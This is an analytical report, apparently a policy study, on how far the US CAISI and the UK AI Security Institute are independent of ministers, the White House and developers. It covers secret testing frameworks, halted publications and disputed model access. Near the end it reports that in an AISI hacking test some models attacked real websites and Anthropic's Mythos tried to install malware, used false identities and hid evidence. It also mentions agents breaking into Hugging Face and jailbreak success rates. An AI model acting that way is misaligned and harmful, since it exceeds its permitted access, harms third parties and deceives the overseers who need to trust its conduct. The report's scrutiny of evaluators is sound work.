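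The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticises the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) for concentrating power in the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would therefore improve the technical checking but do much less about political pressure.

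### A confidential framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the order. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not publish the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using the framework. The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News found that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place.

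OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive". That description comes from the developer whose model was under review. The public does not know what the government tested, what would have counted as a bad result or whether Astra produced one.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a published list of cyber tests might help an attacker, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But these reasons do not apply to every part of the framework. The White House could name the models under review without publishing any test questions, and the public would then know when to expect a finding. It could also explain what a developer has to hand over. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

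### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States dominant in AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

The Force is also supposed to carry out a voluntary White House accord with six developers. Under this plan, Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). It is unclear what the centre would do then. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn raised a similar question with the Associated Press, asking what role government testing would play alongside the companies' internal and hired evaluators.

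Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael is part of a wider shift toward treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. This is a critic's interpretation, but it fits the June order, which gave the central decision to an intelligence agency. Intelligence officials are well placed to read sensitive material, but they have little practice explaining it to the public.

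### The line to the White House

None of the public documents places the centre under Clayton. The reports of a new chain of command instead involve Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

On October 12 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official told the site about the move and blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, gave a more amicable account, saying Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. Reuters, which summarised the report for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department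 for comment.

If the Commerce official is right, the White House began helping to run the centre in about April, the month it pushed Burns out, and the October move strengthened an existing arrangement.

In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

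The two reports support each other because they rely on different sources: current officials spoke to The Information and former ones to the Associated Press. The earlier report describes three people changing their workplace and superiors, while the later one describes informal reporting to a single office. Both may describe the same arrangement at different stages. It is reasonable to conclude that the White House now supervises at least some of the centre's senior staff, but not that it has formally taken over the centre. No named official has confirmed either version.

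The arrangement may already have changed. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Cairncross lost his post in late November to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. An unnamed person told the Journal that Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. The centre's staff now report to Davies if they report to the office, but if they reported to Cairncross personally, they may have one White House superior instead of two.

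### An "independent division"?

CAISI is part of NIST, so the Associated Press's description of it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department" is wrong as a statement of its legal status. Executive decisions alone have set the centre's name and mission. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick described the reform as "under the direction of President Trump". Congress has not put the centre into law, so no statute protects its director or its findings.

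The agency may have meant that the centre is separate from the companies it tests, or that it had a reputation for technical work free of politics. Either description would be fair, but neither amounts to formal independence. The centre never had a protected status, because the president could always instruct the Commerce Secretary, who could pass the instructions on to NIST and the centre. The phrase could therefore also mislead readers about the White House's new role, by implying that the centre lost such a status in 2026.

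Direct reporting therefore adds little to the president's legal authority, but it means that instructions may bypass department officials who might question, delay or record them. Congress would have more trouble tracing an informal request from a White House office to a scientist.

### More interference or more influence?

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could run such bodies.

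Others argued that a place closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Recent events give this view some support. The centre had only a marginal role in the June order and Gold Eagle over the summer, and it can do little for public safety if it is not consulted. Kratsios, one of its reported supervisors, told a House committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

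Both sides may be right, because access to the president's staff makes the centre more useful as an adviser but also gives the public a new reason to wonder who approved the wording of its findings.

There is no public evidence that a White House official has rewritten a technical finding, but officials have reportedly interfered in a smaller way with what the centre may announce. While the administration completed the executive order, White House officials told the centre to take down a notice that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times. The statement the newspaper printed from the White House's spokeswoman did not deny this. It praised Cairncross and described the administration as "working closely together". An instruction to delete a routine notice about partners makes it easier to believe that officials would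 also want a say over an awkward finding.

### The six criteria

The centre does badly on appointment and removal because the administration chooses the head and can dismiss them at once, as happened to Burns. Having NIST's director act as head provides some continuity, but the director then risks losing both posts.

There is less evidence of direction in individual cases. Nobody has publicly shown that an official told the centre what to conclude about a particular model, though no rule prevents the White House from doing so. The reported instruction to remove the notice did concern named companies, however, and the NSA's director now makes the main decision about individual models under the June order.

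The centre's budget gives it little room to resist. FedScoop reported that it received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as in each of the previous two, although AI models became much more capable in that time. Congress controls the money, which gives the centre some protection against a hostile president. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre simply by announcing it, but would not by itself stop a president from dismissing the centre's director.

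The centre cannot compel access, because its agreements with developers and the June framework are voluntary. The government can put pressure on a developer in other ways, as it did when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. But politicians make those decisions, so a centre that relied on such pressure to obtain documents would depend on the people it most needs to be independent of.

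The centre also lacks control over what it publishes. According to the same unnamed sources, administration officials told it in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. But in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on draft guidance from the centre about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. Guidance on method is useful to other testers, and it carries less political risk because it does not judge any company.

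Outside scrutiny may soon improve. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, giving committees leaders with more reason to press the administration for answers. Committees will still face a classified set of tests, a confidential framework and nondisclosure terms that protect what developers share. They can ask the centre's officials whether anyone changed a finding, but they will need to see the original finding to check the answer.

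## How free is the UK institute from ministers, and from Washington?

British ministers have about as much legal power over AISI as the White House has over the US centre, but they have used it more gently. There is no public evidence that a minister has removed AISI's director over a political quarrel or told its staff to stop publishing. But since July 2026 the institute has worked much closer to the prime minister, and in September the White House interfered with its access to American models.

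### A directorate without its department

Andy Burnham became prime minister on July 20, 2026, and merged most of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology into the business ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Four months later, on November 30, AISI's website still described the institute as part of the defunct department.

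Accounts of where the institute went differ slightly. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and dealings with AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reported that responsibility for the institute lay with a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Either arrangement brings it closer to the head of government. Because no Act of Parliament had created the institute, Burnham could move it without one, and a successor could do the same. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that redistributing the department's work would create uncertainty and a loss of focus.

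The new office also houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is meant to bring AI into public services and help the economy grow. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it, so the minister who speaks for AISI in public is also responsible for encouraging people to use the technology it tests. In March, before the reorganisation, Narayan (2026) wrote in a parliamentary answer that the institute works with security officials "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth". That is a respectable aim for a government, but it gives ministers a reason to prefer reassuring findings.

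Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still relies on developers' goodwill for access, and that only legislation could change this.

### Why the name changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that "Safety" in the institute's name would become "Security". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and matched what the public expected. He said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department covered. He had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading part in testing models from any source,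 and had created a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

Ministers may fairly set priorities like these. But Kyle said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects.

Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, saw the renaming as a clear retreat. The institute's stated goal in 2023 had been to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. She argued that the government was becoming friendlier to business and moving closer to US policy. Britain had just declined to sign an international pledge on AI at a summit in Paris, but denied following the United States. On the day of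 the renaming, the department also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so it was courting a company whose models its own staff tested.

The new remit is still wider than the US centre's in one important respect. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. His letter to Onwurah mentioned risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI could therefore examine the redacted differences between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within its remit. It would find it harder to justify reviewing withheld evidence about discrimination.

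Kyle, who had just renamed the institute, told the same audience that its staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be".

### The missing bill

Labour had planned to put more distance between the institute and ministers. Its election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Soon after Labour took office in July 2024, Kyle discussed a forthcoming AI bill with executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and other companies. According to Jackson, the bill would also have turned the institute into an "arm's length government body", which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

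The government had introduced no such bill by December 2025. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blames "competing priorities" for this. The opinion article calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and proposes AISI as the regulator. According to a ministerial answer in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government preferred to leave regulation to existing regulators. AISI would remain an adviser whose findings would inform those regulators.

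We therefore cannot know how much protection the bill would have given. Making the institute a separate legal body would add little if ministers could still dismiss its head at will or approve each report before publication.

Pressure for a statute grew again after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

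Burnham's response at the end of November still relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. One of the four international guardrails he proposed was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government promised to pass a separate cybersecurity bill with tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but as Downing Street described it, the bill would not give AISI a right to see developers' documents.

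### Closer to the prime minister

Jade Leung has the clearest personal link between the institute and the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026 she was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time posts for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

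This change probably loosened the connection a little. Leung no longer combines running the institute's technical work with personally advising the prime minister. But she still advises a body that promotes AI while helping to lead one that looks for faults in it. If AISI attested to the withheld safety evidence of a company whose products the Taskforce wanted the government to buy, readers could reasonably ask whether she had taken part in the attestation. If she had not, the institute could say so publicly.

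Links like hers also have benefits. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI appeared to have more influence across government than its US counterpart and worked with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 the institute took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. People with that background can help the institute handle secret material, and ministers are more likely to act on findings from staff they know.

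Ministers have also backed AISI with money. In October 2026, days before the Budget, they promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer reports that the institute already had a much larger budget than the US centre and more than three times its staff.

AISI can therefore afford to check more of a developer's evidence itself, which makes it less likely to resemble the honest but poorly informed attester in the worked example. But having more money does not mean that it would publish what it found. A budget increase also shows an institute's managers that the minister controls its budget.

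On November 30 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee that he would chair, to pursue AI's opportunities while managing its risks. Narayan had already gained the right to attend Cabinet in July. AISI's advice can now quickly reach the prime minister, who has a larger personal stake in what the institute says in public.

### The letter of November 29

The day before that announcement, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said they were highly uncertain, but warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their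 successors without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham quoted the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The institute published it that afternoon at his request.

There are good reasons to think the letter was candid. It was unlikely to please the developers whose goodwill AISI needs, and it fit poorly with years of ministerial talk about growth. Part of the evidence predates Burnham's interest in the subject. In December 2025, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister, AISI reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five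 months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

The government had presented the December findings more cheerfully. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began its account of the results with improving safeguards and "huge strides", although it admitted that testers could still get around the protections on every system. The department also stressed that AISI's report was not meant to recommend policy.

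By November the prime minister wanted a warning, because in September he had called for a single set of global principles for advanced AI at the UN General Assembly and said that AI would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The letter gave him expert support for this campaign on the eve of an appearance where he could use it. The campaign also gives AISI a bigger role, because the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

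De Zoete and Burnikell may well have written exactly what they believed in the letter, and Burnham may have wanted it published because it helped him. This creates a selection problem for readers, because the prime minister would have had less reason to ask the directors to publish a letter saying the danger was smaller than he supposed.

Calvert's argument about biased advisers implies that bad news is more informative when the people in charge want good news. The December 2025 measurement appeared under a government that was promoting AI for growth, so it is stronger evidence for the warning than the letter is.

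The episode shows that AISI can publish an alarming view when the prime minister agrees with it. No case has yet tested whether it could publish one that embarrassed him. The quoted warnings also concern AI development in general, so readers cannot use them to judge whether any particular developer's withheld evidence supports its claims.

### The missing model

The US Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June showed how completely Washington could control foreign access. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, even one of its own employees inside the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. AISI had already seen both models. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release, according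 to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for a limited group of approved partners, without giving it to AISI. According to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, similar US organisations had received access, and this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision caused concern in the government and inside the institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

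On September 9 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham replied, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested a different model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week.

De Zoete was franker in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, acknowledging that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He added that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release, and that its relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint quotes him. This careful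 wording does not guarantee that AISI will see every important model.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard, so the evidence for the request is fairly strong.

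The American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners. This is a defensible reason, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a country may want to repair its own computers before more people get access. The official also called the request "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had examined Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so if the policy already applied then, it can leave the British time to test.

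It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision. Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico's report, and nobody has said publicly when the White House first approached the company. Mint wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The best evidence is Anthropic's launch announcement. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story, the announcement said the company was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story.

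### Seventeen days

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day he confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

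Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is how long the public knew about the problem, counted from the first newspaper report on September 24 to the second on October 11. By the second report, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for the 40 days since its launch.

The only model Narayan named in the announcement was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google makes, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models AISI was testing. His statement is good evidence that the institute had regained early access to advanced models, but it does not establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

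Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### How Washington can weaken a British attestation

A foreign government can make an attester somewhat less independent by controlling the attester's access, even without editing its reports.

The most direct effect is on which cases the attester sees. If the White House held back only the models it was most worried about, AISI could honestly endorse every developer's case it reviewed and still miss the ones most likely to be unsound. As with suppressed findings, the published record would look better than the full one.

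The threat of losing access could also affect what the institute says about the models it does see. A harsh finding could anger both the developer and the White House, and either could delay the institute's access to the next model. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but its managers have more reason to consider the risk now that they have seen access withdrawn and restored for political reasons.

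When ministers win access by lobbying, the institute's work also depends partly on their relationship with the Trump administration, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A British government that wants both early access and a global agreement may have to decide which to risk. An attestation that an American company's hidden evidence is inadequate could become part of that bargain, even if the people who wrote it considered only the science.

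Distance from Washington has some benefits. The White House cannot dismiss AISI's director or order its staff to delete a web page, as it reportedly ordered the US centre to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute is well placed to be an honest broker because it does not belong to either AI superpower. This is a good argument about how AISI would use evidence, but a foreign institute with no right to that evidence is still in a weak position to get it.

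Parliament could give AISI a right to developers' documents by making disclosure a condition of operating in Britain, but this would only partly protect AISI's access from American power. If a US export restriction then covered those documents, a company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

### Compared with the US centre

AISI's appointments have no more formal protection than the US centre's. No statute fixes its director's term or limits the grounds for dismissal. Its record looks better mainly because British ministers are not known to have treated a director as the White House treated Collin Burns. Political direction also seems milder. Kyle's instructions covered broad areas of risk and kinds of model, and there is no public evidence that a minister has told AISI what to conclude about a particular company.

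AISI's greater funding lets it do work that the US centre cannot, though ministers could remove this advantage in a later budget. AISI's access is arguably less secure, because it depends on developers, British ministers and the US president, while the US centre depends on developers and its own government.

In practice, AISI has more freedom to publish than the US centre. In June, administration officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments, while AISI still issues its own research. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several weaknesses that AISI found in their models, but none that the US centre found. But British ministers influence what the public learns about AISI's access. When a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan (2026), in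 *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. In September a government spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested Astra, and in October Narayan named Argon. Both disclosures were useful to the government at the time. If ministers choose when to reveal a review, the public cannot treat silence about a model as a warning.

Parliament gives AISI better scrutiny than a private institute would face, and de Zoete's admission about Mythos 5.1 came in a letter to one of its committees. But AISI has not always been quick to cooperate. On September 7 Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked to meet AISI almost two months earlier. AISI had only just replied, and had offered a date when Parliament would be in recess.

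## Do the institutes treat their own country's companies more gently?

Since September 2025 the US centre has published at least five evaluations of Chinese AI models but does not appear to have published a separate evaluation of an American one. The British institute has published alarming findings about American models. One would expect this record if each institute went easy on its own country's companies, but it could also result if each published what it was free to publish.

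An institute could favour domestic companies without reporting a false number. It could test their models less often, keep bad results private, publish them late, or describe their models' faults more mildly than a foreign rival's. To detect this, readers would have to compare how it treats domestic and foreign models with similar faults.

### Five evaluations of Chinese models

The White House's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. On September 30, 2025, the centre reported on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

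According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. When the centre used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

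Lutnick used the release to promote American products. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's pages on later Chinese models include no such statement and use plainer language. In July 2026, however, Lutnick posted on social media that the latest results showed America was still ahead.

The table summarises all five evaluations.

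| Date | Chinese model | Main comparison with American models | Result in the Chinese model's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind on almost every benchmark | None among the main findings, apart from fast-growing use |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Ahead of both on one maths test |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks |
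| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older | Resisted every public hijacking attack |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well behind the leaders on cyber tasks | Stronger than the previous best open model |

American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. The centre's predecessor evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute in 2024, but the more recent news items NIST lists for the centre are about measurement methods, AI agents and DeepSeek.

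### Were the comparisons fair?

The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on how the centre combined its tests. It used item response theory, a method for comparing students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. The centre found the values that best fit all the successes and failures, then converted the abilities to points. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On this basis CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

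The single scale combines results that vary widely, so a different mix of tests would have produced a different lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science and mathematics, and came within five percentage points on two more. It lost by 14 to 17 points on the other three, which tested hacking puzzles, software engineering and abstract reasoning.

Outsiders cannot see the software engineering and reasoning tasks behind two of those large gaps. There is good reason to keep them private, since developers can train a model on a public test until it scores higher than its ability warrants. The centre also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that DeepSeek failed. But anyone checking the eight-month figure has to trust the centre about unpublished evidence, much as the reader of an attestation would.

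DeepSeek reported that the model matched American models that were only two months old. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while the centre found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software benchmark. The Chinese developers have an interest in high scores, so their disagreement with the centre does not show that the centre was biased.

The centre's setup of the American models is more questionable. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. It then switched the safeguards back on to measure how well the models resisted misuse. GLM-5.2 had no outer safeguards in either set of tests, because someone who downloads it would not get any.

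Each choice is defensible by itself, and the centre disclosed both. But together they let the American models score as high as possible on capability in one configuration and on safety in another. The public versions have the safeguards on, so ordinary customers may not get the capability the centre measured. The centre also did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, where the results might have differed.

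Other choices helped the Chinese models. The centre tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai, and the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without it. The centre also reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder than other open models to hijack with instructions planted in the emails or documents it reads.

The centre has also published a result that favoured a Chinese company and conflicted with its own earlier message. In 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on a single American model that was 35% cheaper on average. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability.

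British measurements give some independent support to the US centre's cyber results. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same cyber capabilities as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The US centre found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a gap of about four months. Britain has little to gain from exaggerating the American lead, so the agreement makes it less likely that the US centre deliberately distorted its cyber figures. The two sets of results are not fully independent, however, because the US centre runs many of its tests on the British institute's software.

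### A halt with exceptions

In June 2026, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments. The halt was meant to last while the administration implemented the June executive order, according to the unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times. The centre kept evaluating models internally.

At least two more assessments then came out, both of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8, but it cites Z.ai's market value on July 17, so the centre must have finished it later. The Kimi K3 assessment, which the centre did with AISI, followed on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI released the model.

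Nobody has publicly explained why these reports could appear. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt, or approved the two reports one by one. If security was the reason for the halt, the exceptions are odd, because the Kimi K3 assessment is entirely about how well a model can attack computer networks. But defenders may have urgently needed to know about a model that anyone could soon download.

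*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gave less information about the American models than the GLM-5.2 report, in which the centre named GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and printed their scores. In the Kimi K3 assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. The institutes did not name those models in the text, so readers could not tell which companies' products were most dangerous if misused.

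OpenAI, the leading American developer, had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power and publicly called for it to have more resources, which makes it harder to see the halt as a favour to the AI industry. The company may have wanted a credible evaluator, or it may have preferred a familiar civilian office to the security agencies.

The administration finished its testing framework at the start of August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The centre did issue its draft guidance on methods that month.

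### The questions from Congress

The first objection came from the Republican senator Ted Budd, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House on June 26 and sent Lutnick a copy. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He particularly valued its reports on DeepSeek, because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. So a supporter of publication can have a political preference about what the centre publishes.

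The August questions that the Associated Press reported seem to come from an August 13 letter signed only by Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the removal of two directors, the deletion of the notice about testing agreements and the block on assessment reports. The Associated Press mentioned no reply in its November coverage.

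Most of Khanna's letter is about a different omission. CAISI's 2025 evaluations had measured Chinese censorship and propaganda. In December, for example, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The three evaluations in 2026 contain no such results, although the Action Plan had specifically asked for them.

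The centre had dropped these results from its reports by May. This complicates the case for favouritism, because an institute that wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have kept the test that made them look worst. The reported halt came later, so it cannot be the reason. Lack of staff or a change in diplomatic priorities might explain the omission, but the centre has given readers no reason.

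Five Senate Democrats sent a letter on August 3, separate from Khanna's. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they asked how the administration decides to restrict access to American models and warned that an unpredictable process would push customers towards Chinese ones.

### What the British institute found in American models

AISI tests models' cyber capabilities by setting them hacking challenges in simulated networks, often without many of the restrictions on the public versions. In July 2026 it gave models unrestricted internet access during one such exercise. In 10 of 122 test runs, the model went after real websites instead of the simulated targets, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, which mistakenly described the runs as 122 different AI systems.

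The most worrying behaviour came from Anthropic's Mythos, which tried to install malicious software, used false identities to win people's approval and then tried to hide the evidence. AISI said this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting. None of the attempts caused harm outside the test.

These results do not measure how often the public version of Mythos would behave this way, because AISI gave the models hacking tasks under unusual conditions. The 8% figure also combines different models, so it cannot be used to rank companies.

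The episode reflected badly on AISI itself. It acknowledged that it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision, and it suspended further tests of Mythos. It also reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator. An institute that hid bad news to protect its minister would have been tempted to hide this incident, although that would have been hard once two other bodies knew.

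The US centre's reports cite figures about American models, such as the 8% of malicious requests they answered, to show how much worse a Chinese model is. AISI's main finding, by contrast, was that a leading American model had behaved dangerously.

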